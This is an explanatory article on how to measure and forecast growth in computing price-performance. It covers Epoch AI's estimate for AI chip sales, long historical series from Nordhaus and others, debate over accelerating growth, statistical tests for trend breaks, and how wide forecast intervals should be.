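The middles of these two quarters are 2.75 years apart, so the end points alone give

growth = (2.32 / 0.92)^(1/2.75) − 1 = 40% a year

Epoch AI instead fitted a line to all 12 quarters and found growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%. Repeating the calculation above for every quarter shows why the fitted rate differs from the rate between the end points.

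| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

The first quarter was about 29% above the fitted line and the last only 9% above it, so comparing just those two quarters understates growth. In the first quarter, buyers spent nearly a third of their money on chips in the "other" group, which offered much better value than the H100. As H100 sales rose sharply, average value for money fell.

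Price-performance barely changed until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. By the last quarter of 2025, those two chips made up 79% of spending, and average price-performance rose only 2.5% from the quarter before. Growth could therefore stay slow until another generation sells in large numbers.

The interval of 36% to 66% is probably too narrow. Epoch AI calculated it by bootstrap resampling, which refits the line to many random samples of the data. But neighbouring quarters share many of the same chips and prices, so they are not independent.

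Epoch AI's dashboard of AI trends, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 49% a year. The estimate excludes sales from 2026 because Epoch AI did not yet consider its figures for them complete, so it cannot show how the 2026 memory shortage affected what AI buyers got for their money.

### How much the 49% depends on its assumptions

#### Peak speed and number format

All the speeds are theoretical peaks. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia calculates them at a boosted clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. If every chip falls short of its peak by the same percentage, the estimated growth rate is still right.

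The choice of number format affects estimated growth, even though Total Processing Performance adjusts for it. The GB300's rating is about 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits. Epoch AI appears to use the higher rating. It puts the GB300's price at about 5.5 times the P100's launch price in 2025 dollars, or roughly $42,000. At that price, the GB300 would need a rating of about 60,000 to have 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar.

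For someone who uses 8-bit numbers, the GB300's performance per dollar is about a third lower than in the table. Refitting the line with this lower figure reduces estimated growth from 49% to about 40% a year, and using only the end points with the same figure gives 31%. The assumption about this chip therefore changes the estimate by as much as the choice between end points and a fitted line.

#### Estimated prices and sales

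Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing reported revenue among products, then dividing each product's revenue by its estimated average price (*AI Chip Sales Documentation*). If the estimated price is too high, the estimate has too few chips and therefore too little computing power for the same revenue. For example, if the GB300 cost 10% less than assumed, average computing power per dollar for the last quarter of 2025 would rise by 6%, and growth between the end points would be 43% instead of 40%.

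Epoch AI's changelog describes a bug that had made its assumed prices for Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Fixing it raised estimated H100 and H200 sales above the number that Nvidia appeared to have disclosed. The researchers then raised their price assumptions slightly, which left estimated total sales almost unchanged. Company disclosures can thus help correct price assumptions, but only for chips whose makers publish sales figures.

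The estimate uses one price for each chip across all quarters, except for the H100 and H200. It leaves out later discounts and price rises, and it applies the same price to a small customer as to a company that orders a hundred thousand chips.

#### Google and Amazon chips

Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres, so for most of this period the chips had no sale price. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates the manufacturing cost and adds the profit margin of Broadcom, which supplies them. Nvidia's prices include its own profit margin, which is usually larger than Broadcom's. Part of the TPU v6e's advantage over the GB300 in the table comes from this difference, because the TPU's estimated price is close to its cost.

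This had only a modest effect on the average in 2025 because buyers spent little on the two chips listed separately. If Trainium2 and the TPU v6e had cost 2.5 times as much, the average for the last quarter would have been 7% lower. But the effect could grow, because moving a fifth of that quarter's spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e would raise the average by 31% without either chip improving.

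Such a shift may already have started. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Since 2024, the computing power of all AI chips sold has typically grown by about 25% per quarter. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to other companies, so researchers may soon need two prices for the same chip: what Google pays and what its customers pay.

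#### Better chips or different purchases

Nearly all the measured growth after 2023 comes from changes in which chips people bought, because the estimate holds most prices fixed and a chip's speed does not change after release. Much of this growth is technical progress, since buyers were replacing older chips with better ones. But the average also changes when buyers switch between chips for other reasons.

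Average performance per dollar can rise because the mix of buyers changes. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on exports to China, and it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It took 11% of spending in the first quarter of 2025, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average by 9%. By the end of 2025 its sales had fallen to almost nothing, so the average rose partly because buyers who had few other choices were no longer in the data.

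A researcher can separate the two effects by recalculating the average with some chips left out, as here, or with each company's share of spending held constant. A large difference from the original result shows that purchasing patterns matter, but neither calculation gives the true rate of technical progress.

### Choosing between all chips, the best and the most bought

The best available chip can stay the same while the average purchase improves rapidly. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e had the highest performance per dollar from its first sales in the third quarter of 2024 through the end of 2025. Its performance per dollar rose by less than 4%, entirely because inflation reduced its price in constant dollars. The average performance per dollar of all purchases more than doubled over the same period, from 1.03 to 2.32.

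The spending-weighted average is the most suitable measure for forecasting how much computing the AI industry will get from its budget. It reflects what companies can obtain, given that they need chips that work with existing software and are available in large numbers. Its main weakness is that it covers only three years and one major change of chip generation.

A single buyer who can choose freely should look instead at the best chip, at a price that buyer would pay. The TPU v6e's low cost to Google, for example, did not help a company that could not buy one. Researchers also need to define "best" before choosing the data, because the fastest chip is often not the best value.

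Counting every model equally makes sense for a longer history, because sales records rarely go back far enough. The researcher should first limit the catalogue to the relevant kind of chip. Our World in Data, for instance, includes only GPUs used to train large AI models or designed for machine learning. But it uses their 32-bit speed, so it leaves out most of the gain from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats.

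## Choosing the period and the curve

A single growth rate describes a whole period well only if price-performance follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line bends, the rate depends on which years the researcher includes. Nordhaus, whose series starts with hand calculation, fitted a line to the cost of computing on 235 devices and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The table shows his results converted to yearly growth in computing power per constant dollar.

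| Period | Growth per year | Gain in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 1.1× |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 91× |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 70× |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 38× |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 8.7× |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 1,700× |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 440× |

A researcher would report growth of 24% a year using data from 1975 to 1985, and 110% using data from the next decade. Nordhaus could not establish when the slowdown began or what caused it. When he compared the median device of each decade instead, growth had already fallen to 36% a year between the 1960s and the 1970s.

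### Growth rates in the long series

According to AI Impacts, the 2001 draft of Nordhaus's paper found growth of about 55% a year from 1940. The rate was under 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% after 1980. His 2007 version gives 45% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 90% after that.

Other researchers have made similar estimates. In a 2008 study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom used prices and speeds compiled by John McCallum. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) extended an older dataset to 2014. AI Impacts examined a Wikipedia table of what a billion FLOP/s cost at different dates.

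| Series | Years | Performance measure | Tenfold time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 draft | 1940–2001 | Standard operations | 5.3 years | 55% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s to about 2002 | MIPS | 5.6 years | 51% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | To about 2002 | LINPACK FLOP/s | 7.7 years | 35% |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1940–2014 | MIPS | 5.2 years | 56% |
| Wikipedia's table | 1961–2015 | FLOP/s | 3.9 years | 82% |

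Sandberg and Bostrom also fitted separate curves to 20-year periods. The times for a tenfold increase clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, which correspond to growth of 69%, 30% and 93% a year. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because makers sold many cheap home computers with weak processors. If so, part of the slowdown came from a change in the mix of computers on sale.

The growth estimate also depends on the price of the machines. When Sandberg and Bostrom compared only computers of similar price, growth ranged from 38% to 71% a year, and the cheapest class improved fastest.

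The difference between the two measures explains only part of the gap between 51% annual growth in MIPS per dollar and 35% in FLOP/s per dollar. Speed alone grew tenfold every 7.1 years in MIPS, or 38% a year. Sandberg and Bostrom's exponent of 0.89 converts that to 33% a year in FLOP/s. With the same fall in prices, FLOP/s per dollar would then have grown about 46% a year. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in which machines have LINPACK results, and from noise, since the 95% interval for the FLOP/s rate runs from 28% to 43%.

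AI Impacts considered the Wikipedia table dubious because many entries had no citation and the existing citations often lacked detail. They spent about half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 price and failed. The listed price was less than a tenth of the lowest they could find. If it was ten times too low, correcting it would reduce estimated growth since 1961 from 82% to 74% a year, and since 1997 from 107% to 82% a year. The table also had only two entries from before 1990, so AI Impacts relied on Sandberg and Bostrom for the long-run trend in FLOP/s.

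### How much of the data is the same

The estimates of 55% and 56% a year both draw on Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. Much of the data in Nordhaus's draft came from the book, as did most of the data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, which Muehlhauser and Rieber extended. An error in the book could therefore affect all of these estimates in the same direction. If Moravec's figure for performance per dollar in 1940 were ten times too low, the true rate in Muehlhauser and Rieber's series would be 51% instead of 56%.

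Sandberg and Bostrom's 51% is a better check because it is based on McCallum's list, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec. But Nordhaus also used that list for later machines in his 2007 version, so the two studies are not independent of each other either. AI Impacts suspected that all the series drew on similar sources and recommended checking Moravec's data, because so many researchers reuse it.

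Estimates that share sources can still differ. For the decades before 1940, Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show growth of about 12% a year, while Nordhaus's draft shows a slight decline. Reliable records from that period are scarce, so the result can depend on how a few machines are treated.

### Testing the plain exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth rates had been constant. They took six series from Koh and Magee's data, covering storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without dividing by cost. Five of the six reach back to the 19th century. They fitted the curve

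ln(performance) = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λ × (a + b × year))

As λ approaches zero, this becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If λ is negative, growth accelerates, and the doubling time changes by λ × ln 2 each year. If λ is −0.05, for example, the doubling time shortens by about 0.035 years each year, so it falls from four years to about six months in a century.

The estimate of λ was negative in all six series, and each 95% interval excluded zero. The test also allowed for the tendency of machines from neighbouring years to lie on the same side of the trend.

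Rejecting a constant rate does not show which curve is right. Nagy and colleagues compared four:

| Curve | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| Plain exponential | Constant |
| Two-piece exponential | Constant, with one change |
| Double exponential | Rises by a constant percentage each year |
| Power function (the formula above, with λ below zero) | Rises until it becomes infinite on a particular date |

On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-piece curve did better than the power function in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the power function in four. The differences were too small to choose between the three curves, although their extrapolations diverge enormously. The power function cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies infinite performance, which is physically impossible.

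The two-piece curve also has a statistical advantage that the score may not fully remove. A computer can try every year as the break and keep the one that best fits the data, which usually improves the fit even when the true rate never changed. Nagy and colleagues did not treat their break dates as technological revolutions, and they warned that a curve's fit to past data is an unreliable guide to how well it will predict.

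### The argument for accelerating growth

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that the growth rate keeps rising. His best-known chart shows the computing power that $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards, across five technologies from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. According to *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), which updates the chart, the computing power that $1,000 bought doubled every two years over the century and every year over the last 30 years.

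Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* gives a theoretical reason. He assumes that computing speed is proportional to the world's knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed multiplied by the resources people put into computing. If those resources grow exponentially at rate c, knowledge W follows

dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W

and therefore

ln W = constant + (k/c) × e^(ct)

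Knowledge grows as a double exponential because its logarithm grows exponentially, and speed follows the same curve. This conclusion depends heavily on speed being exactly proportional to knowledge. If speed instead rose with the square root of knowledge, the same equations would eventually give ordinary exponential growth in speed at rate c. The appendix shows that acceleration is possible under certain assumptions, but data are needed to test them.

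*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Kurzweil's curve to recent hardware. It adds a $270 graphics card to the chart, finds it close to the trend, and calculates a current doubling time of 0.93 years. It argues that estimates of two to three years cover only one technology, whose progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, while over a longer period new technologies replace old ones before progress stops. This is the best argument for a long series, because a short one cannot include a change of technology that hasn't happened yet.

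The post also argues that ten-year forecasts assuming a constant growth rate would have been consistently too low during the past century. Nordhaus's results support this for forecasts that used the average rate since 1900, but mostly contradict it for forecasts that used only the latest period's rate. Forecasts of the second kind would have been too high by factors of 1.3 to 4.3 if made in 1955, 1965, 1975 or 1995, and too low by a factor of 86 if made in 1945 and 190 if made in 1985.

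The post forecasts a thousandfold gain in the seven years to 2030, compared with tenfold at a constant rate. Its doubling time of 0.93 years would give only about 180-fold if it stayed the same. To reach a thousandfold, the doubling time would have to fall to about half a year by 2030. The author described the curve as fitted by eye and the forecast as rough. Growth has been much slower so far, with a doubling time of about 1.7 years for AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

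### Objections to the accelerating curve

Commenters on the post objected that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that erasing information requires a minimum of energy. The author replied that price-performance can also rise because prices fall. That is true, but cutting profits can only help once. One commenter noted that Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and direct costs of $17 billion in its 2024 financial year. Selling everything at direct cost would have raised price-performance by a factor of 3.6, which is less than two years of growth at the post's rate.

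A former chip designer among the commenters pointed to a slowdown in Wikipedia's list of prices. Performance per dollar rose a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003, but the next hundredfold rise took nine years and the one after that took eleven. Annual growth therefore fell from 115% to 67% and then to 52%. It would have risen if the curve were accelerating, although AI Impacts had found an earlier version of the list unreliable.

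Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, argues that Moore's law never accurately described the development of microelectronics. The law first referred to the number of components on the cheapest type of chip, then to the number of transistors on the most complex one, then to processor power, and finally to computing power at a fixed cost. Someone defending the law could choose whichever version matched the data.

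Moore's 1975 calculation shows how much this freedom can matter. Tuomi found that Moore used a figure of about 64,000 components, although the memory chip he cited stored only 16,384 bits. Starting from a single component in 1959, the larger number gives growth of 100% a year and the smaller one gives 83%. Both rates are very high, so the example casts doubt on the precision of Moore's law more than on rapid growth. The choice between the best chips and ordinary ones matters more. Most of the 1977 and 1978 Intel chips that Moore plotted were ten to a thousand times less complex than the maximum shown by his curve.

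Kurzweil replied to Tuomi by comparing two computers. In 1967 he had used a machine at MIT that ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, and he had recently bought a 1,000 MIPS machine for $2,000. If the first cost $3 million and 36 years separated them, speed per dollar grew by an average of 54% a year. But Tuomi had never denied that computers improved enormously. Muehlhauser and Rieber explain that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely. Comparing two machines cannot show whether the rate was constant, because a constant rate, a rising rate and a path with long pauses can all connect the same two points.

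Modis, another critic of Kurzweil, argues that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a limit. This is plausible for any single technology, but it doesn't help much with forecasting unless researchers can estimate the limit. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, fitted S-curves to many random resamples of two datasets. The median projection for 2100 was 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar with Koh and Magee's data. With Nordhaus's 2001 data, it was 6.4 × 10^8 in nearly equivalent units, about a trillionth as much. The two datasets barely constrain where growth will level off, even though they share many sources and show similar growth since 1940.

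### Record machines and number formats

Nagy and colleagues used only machines that outperformed every earlier machine in their data. Kurzweil's chart also shows the best machines of each period. This approach avoids having to collect every model, but it can exaggerate acceleration if the dataset contains more machines for later years, just as a larger catalogue can raise PassMark's top scores.

The size of this effect depends on how much machines differ. In Cannon's list of computers, a typical machine's performance per dollar was about double or half the value on the fitted line. With that much variation, the best of 50 machines would on average offer 4.8 times the performance per dollar of a typical one. If a dataset grew from one machine a year to 50 over five decades, true growth of 40% a year would look like 44%. That could slightly bend the curve, but it could not create the jump in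 the 1940s from almost no growth to 57% a year. Nordhaus found that jump, and the faster growth after 1985, without restricting his data to record machines.

Using only record-setting machines also hides slowdowns. If performance per dollar falls for seven years, no machine sets a new record, so the series has no new points. A curve fitted to the earlier records would continue upwards unless the researcher noticed the gap.

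Mixing number formats can have a larger effect over short periods. The LessWrong post lists the speeds of two Nvidia chips as 8-bit, but a commenter pointed out that the RTX 4090's figure was for ordinary 16- or 32-bit arithmetic. The H100's figure was twice its normal 8-bit speed because it was for calculations where the chip can skip zeros. The table compares the post's figures with normal 8-bit speeds, in trillions of operations per second per $1,000.

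| Chip | Price in the post | As listed in the post | Normal 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $1,600 | 52 | 413 |
| H100 | $30,603 | 129 | 65 |

In the post's table, the H100 offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the RTX 4090. But when both chips are compared using the same number format and without skipping zeros, the RTX 4090 offers 6.4 times as much as the H100.

On the RTX 4090, switching from 32-bit speed to 8-bit speed with skipped zeros raises the rated speed 16-fold. If a researcher made that switch during a 20-year series, true growth of 40% a year would appear as 61%. In a 123-year series, it would appear as 43%. The graphics card that the post's author added to Kurzweil's chart has a 32-bit speed, so this error does not explain why it lies near the curve. But its price covers only the card. Adding $700 for the rest of a PC would lower its performance per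 dollar by a factor of 3.6, which would hardly be visible on a chart covering a century.

Record selection and number formats therefore cannot explain away the acceleration during the 20th century. They matter much more for judging whether growth has recently accelerated or slowed.

### The slowdown since the mid-2000s

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For processors, they combined SPEC benchmark results with prices from PassMark and two other websites. They fitted a line whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because engineers could no longer keep fitting more transistors into the same area without using more power, and 2015 to divide the remaining years roughly evenly.

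The paper gives its rates as percentages, but they are changes in the base-10 logarithm of cost. A stated fall of 14.2% a year means that performance per dollar grew by a factor of 10^0.142, or 39%. Nordhaus's published rates use natural logarithms, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The table gives ordinary yearly growth in performance per constant dollar.

| Hardware and test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
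|---|---|---|---|
| Processors: integer, many tasks at once | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Processors: integer, one task | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Processors: floating-point, many tasks at once | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Processors: floating-point, one task | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| GPUs: 32-bit peak speed | | 39% (from 2006) | 21% |

Computation generally kept getting cheaper after 2015, but more slowly, and floating-point speed on a single task became more expensive. Demand for that kind of computing and the shortages after 2020 may have contributed, although the slowdown began before the pandemic. Amazon's cloud computing prices also fell more slowly from the mid-2010s.

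The GPU results come from the same 470 models from which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated growth of 33% a year. A fit that allows one change of slope gives 39% a year before 2015 and 21% after it, so the single rate describes neither period well.

The overall rate for chips depends on how quickly users moved from CPUs to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no sales data, so they tried different assumptions about the GPUs' share of computing. They estimated growth after 2015 at 4% a year if that share reached only 5% by 2022, and 21% if it reached 50%. The higher rate is slightly faster than for GPUs alone because the average cost of computing fell both as GPUs improved and as users switched to them from more expensive CPUs.

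These results cover an earlier period, and AI chips have improved considerably faster since 2023. Improvement did slow for the hardware that Coyle and Hampton measured, but the slowdown did not continue in the main product that AI developers now buy. Coyle and Hampton did not test every possible year, so their choice of 2015 does not date the slowdown precisely.

### Estimating a rate when the trend may have changed

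A researcher should begin by fixing the performance measure, number format and type of hardware, and by deciding whether to include all machines or only the best. Making these choices after seeing the results makes it easy to find whichever trend one expected. The next step is to fit several periods of the same length. Nordhaus's slopes give these averages for 20-year periods:

| Period | Growth per year |
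|---|---|
| 1945–1965 | 55% |
| 1955–1975 | 48% |
| 1965–1985 | 34% |
| 1975–1995 | 62% |
| 1985–2005 | 97% |

The average rate for 1945 to 2006 is 60%, but no single 20-year period can represent the whole. The periods in the table overlap, so the five rates are not independent estimates.

If the rates differ, the researcher can test for a break. The Chow test, which Nordhaus used, compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a chosen date:

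F = [(S1 − S2) / 2] / [S2 / (n − 4)]

S1 is the sum of squared distances from the single line, S2 is the sum for the two separate lines, and n is the number of machines. Suppose 40 machines give an S1 of 20 and an S2 of 15. Then F is (5 / 2) / (15 / 36), or 6.0. If growth had not changed, F would exceed about 3.3 less than 5% of the time, so a value of 6.0 would be good evidence of a break.

That threshold applies only if the researcher chose the date for a reason outside the data, such as a change in chip design. If a computer searched for the best date, a fair test requires simulation. The researcher generates many artificial series with one constant growth rate and the same scatter as the real data, searches each for its best break, and counts how often F exceeds 6.0. The artificial series should also reproduce any tendency for neighbouring machines to fall on the same side of the line.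 Even a clear result may leave the date uncertain. Nordhaus's best estimate was 1944, but the data could not reliably distinguish it from nearby years.

Before choosing a more complicated curve, the researcher should hide the last five or ten years of data, fit each curve to the rest and compare the predictions with what happened. A curve that bends upwards will often fit the past better simply because it is more flexible. As an example of a failed projection, Muehlhauser and Rieber cite Kurzweil's 2005 book, which used an industry forecast to extend the growth of processor clock speeds to 2016, but clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially in 2004.

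The final estimate should include the spread between periods as well as the statistical error of the main fit. For Sandberg and Bostrom's MIPS data, the 95% interval for the time for a tenfold gain was 5.3 to 5.9 years, but separate 20-year periods gave 3.5 to 8.7 years. Over 20 years, the narrow range implies a gain of 2,500 to 5,900 times, and the wide range 200 to 520,000 times. Sandberg and Bostrom sensibly used the wide range for their projections, but they labelled it a 95% confidence interval when it is just the range of rates in past periods. The chance that future growth will fall outside it is therefore unknown.

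## Using the estimate in a forecast: personal or laboratory data

A growth rate is useful for a forecast only if it comes from machines similar to the ones in the forecast. Personal computers and laboratory supercomputers differ in almost every way that matters for a forecast.

| | Personal computers | Laboratory supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | Up to millions, but few with a recorded price | Perhaps ten to twenty with a usable price |
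| Prices | Open-market prices, which owners may misremember | Public contracts, which may include buildings or reflect a supplier's loss |
| Speed | Mostly measured, on benchmarks whose versions change | Measured and peak, on one benchmark since 1993 |
| Years covered | Mainly since the 2000s | Since the 1970s, with gaps of years between leading machines |
| Independence | Many buyers, but the same few chips and the same shortages | Few suppliers, and some budgets based on earlier trends |
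| Left out | People who keep no receipts and run no benchmarks | Company machines and those a government keeps quiet about |
| Likeness to AI hardware | Graphics cards with related chips but no fast links between them | Similar chips and networks, bought for 64-bit arithmetic |

Personal data are most useful when they consist of many dated receipts for new machines, because anyone could have paid those prices. If the receipts varied as much as the entries in Cannon's list, 1,000 a year would give each year's average to within about 5%. People also buy computers every month, so a change in the trend shows up quickly, whereas the leading American laboratories buy a record-setting machine only every few years.

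The strongest argument for using laboratory data is that it includes decades of speeds from the same documented test. Laboratory machines are also close to the limit of what engineers can build, and their prices, unlike those of home computers, include the cost of making thousands of chips work together.

Neither kind of machine closely matches the hardware that runs AI. *Transformative AI and Compute* uses Thompson and Spanuth's distinction between a fast lane and a slow lane in computing. Programs in the fast lane have enough demand and similar enough calculations to get specialised chips, while those in the slow lane have to run on general-purpose processors, which improve more slowly. AI is in the fast lane and most home computing is in the slow one. This probably explains much of the gap between the 16% a year that Bergal found for consumer processors and the 49% for AI chips.

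### Matching the data to the question

Personal data suit questions about when an individual will be able to afford a fixed amount of computing. If the computing costs C today, the buyer's budget is B and price-performance grows by a fraction g each year, the wait is

years = ln(C / B) / ln(1 + g)

For example, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. In 2023 it cost about $30,600, but at the price-performance of an RTX 4090 gaming card, the same speed would have cost about $4,800. For someone with $2,000, the wait depends on both the starting price and the growth rate:

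| Starting price | Growth of 20% a year | Growth of 33% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $30,600 (H100) | 15.0 years | 9.6 years |
| $4,800 (gaming cards) | 4.8 years | 3.1 years |

Starting a forecast from the wrong product's price changes the result more than using the wrong growth rate. A forecast for a program that runs on gaming cards should use gaming card prices, which personal data record. These prices are lower than the H100's, but they are misleading for a program that needs the H100's larger memory or its fast links to other chips.

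Laboratory data are useful for forecasting how large the biggest scientific machine will be, but the forecaster has to project spending as well as price-performance. If peak speed kept growing by 55% a year, as it did from Summit to El Capitan, the biggest machine in 2028 would reach about 16 exaFLOP/s. The Next Platform expects Oak Ridge's Discovery, due that year, to reach only about 6.8 exaFLOP/s. A published plan is therefore better evidence than the trend for the next few years.

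The same applies to the biggest AI machine, which no longer belongs to a laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. El Capitan's 64-bit peak equals that of about 42,000 H100s, although the comparison with Colossus 2 is rough because AI developers use numbers with fewer bits. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Companies take about two years to build a data centre of this scale, so their construction plans show roughly what will exist in two years.

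Sales records are better than either source for estimating how much computing AI companies will get for their money, or how much the world will have, because they weight AI chips by what buyers spend. Forecasters can also use them to separate growth in the number of chips from growth in the power of each one. For instance, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but the number of chips rose only about 65%, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful.

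Sales records cover only a few years, so a forecaster looking ten years ahead should use them to set the starting level and check their growth rate against a catalogue of similar chips that covers a longer period.

### How errors grow

An error in the starting level stays the same size in percentage terms, but an error in the growth rate compounds.

| Growth per year | Gain in 5 years | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 20 years |
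|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5× | 6.2× | 38× |
| 30% | 3.7× | 14× | 190× |
| 40% | 5.4× | 29× | 840× |
| 50% | 7.6× | 58× | 3,300× |

Forecasts that assume 20% and 50% annual growth differ by a factor of 3 after five years, 9 after ten and 87 after twenty. Both rates are plausible given the historical data, depending on the hardware and period.

A disagreement of this kind affected forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years from 2025, or grow 32% a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, forecast the price of computing. Their median answers imply a doubling every 4.1 years, or growth of 18% a year. Between 2025 and 2050, price-performance would grow about 1,000-fold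 at Cotra's rate and about 70-fold at the superforecasters' rate.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the tournament's answers into Cotra's model. The probability that the computing needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. The two main reasons were slower growth in spending, which mattered more, and slower growth in price-performance.

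### Why a narrow interval around the slope is not enough

The confidence interval around a fitted slope describes how precisely the data determine past growth. Using it as a forecast interval assumes that future price-performance will stay close to the same straight line. But a shock can shift price-performance permanently. If a new chip design arrives two years late, for example, later designs may be late too, and price-performance may never return to the old line.

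Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a forecasting method around this possibility. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random surprise, and the surprises accumulate. The forecast starts from the latest value instead of the fitted line. With m past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

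variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm. The term τ comes from future surprises and remains even if the forecaster knows the true growth rate exactly. The term τ²/m comes from not knowing that rate. For a ten-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes, future surprises account for two-thirds of the variance, and an interval around the slope leaves them out entirely.

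Farmer and Lafond's data on transistor costs show the size of the difference. The cost fell by 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, with a K of 0.24, over 38 years of data. The calculation for the next ten years has four steps:

1. Ten years at this rate lower the logarithm by 5.0, so a dollar buys e^5, or about 150 times, as many transistors.
2. Uncertainty about the growth rate alone has a standard deviation of 10 × 0.24 / √37 = 0.39. The 95% interval then extends a factor of 2.2 either way.
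3. Including future surprises raises the standard deviation to 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37) = 0.86, which is a factor of 5.7 either way.
4. Surprises in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Allowing for this nearly doubles the variance and widens the interval to a factor of 10 either way.

The last step is needed to match past errors. Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting past costs of 53 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels, using only earlier data. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes in cost. When they treated the surprises as independent, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the actual ones. When they instead assumed that each surprise was followed the next year by another 63% as large, the predicted errors fitted the actual ones well.

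The same calculation for three kinds of hardware in their data gives very wide ranges:

| Hardware | Growth per dollar per year | K | Median gain in 10 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 65% | 0.24 | 150× | 14× to 1,500× |
| DRAM memory | 57% | 0.38 | 90× | 2× to 3,700× |
| Hard drives | 79% | 0.32 | 330× | 10× to 11,000× |

These ranges illustrate the method and are not forecasts for today's hardware. They are wide partly because fast-improving technologies are less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. If price-performance grows 40% a year, K would be about 0.28.

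With a K of 0.28, the 95% interval for a ten-year forecast extends a factor of about 47 in either direction when the record has five past yearly changes, 16 when it has twenty and 13 when it has forty. The extra decades in laboratory data therefore narrow the interval only slightly, and they may make the forecast worse if the growth rate has changed. Collecting more personal computers for each year makes that year's average more precise, but it doesn't remove future surprises.

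In Epoch AI's sales data for AI chips, the 90% interval for past growth is 36% to 66% a year, which would give a gain of between 4.7 and 13 times in five years. Applying Farmer and Lafond's formula to the 12 quarterly averages gives a median gain of 5.4 times and a much wider 90% interval, from 1.4 to 20. Allowing for correlation between surprises in neighbouring quarters widens it to between 0.9 and 31, which includes the possibility of no progress in five years. The formula's results are rough because Farmer and Lafond tested it on yearly data.

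The model has other limits when applied to hardware:

- It needs one value for each year, such as an average or the best available price. A list of individual purchases would exaggerate K, because one poor-value laptop has no effect on the next year's prices.
- It treats every surprise as permanent, including temporary price rises such as the memory shortage.
- Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept those whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones these would be, so real forecasts may have larger errors.

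Forecasting from production instead of time doesn't avoid these errors. In an experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared experience curves with simple time trends. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

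### How past forecasts turned out

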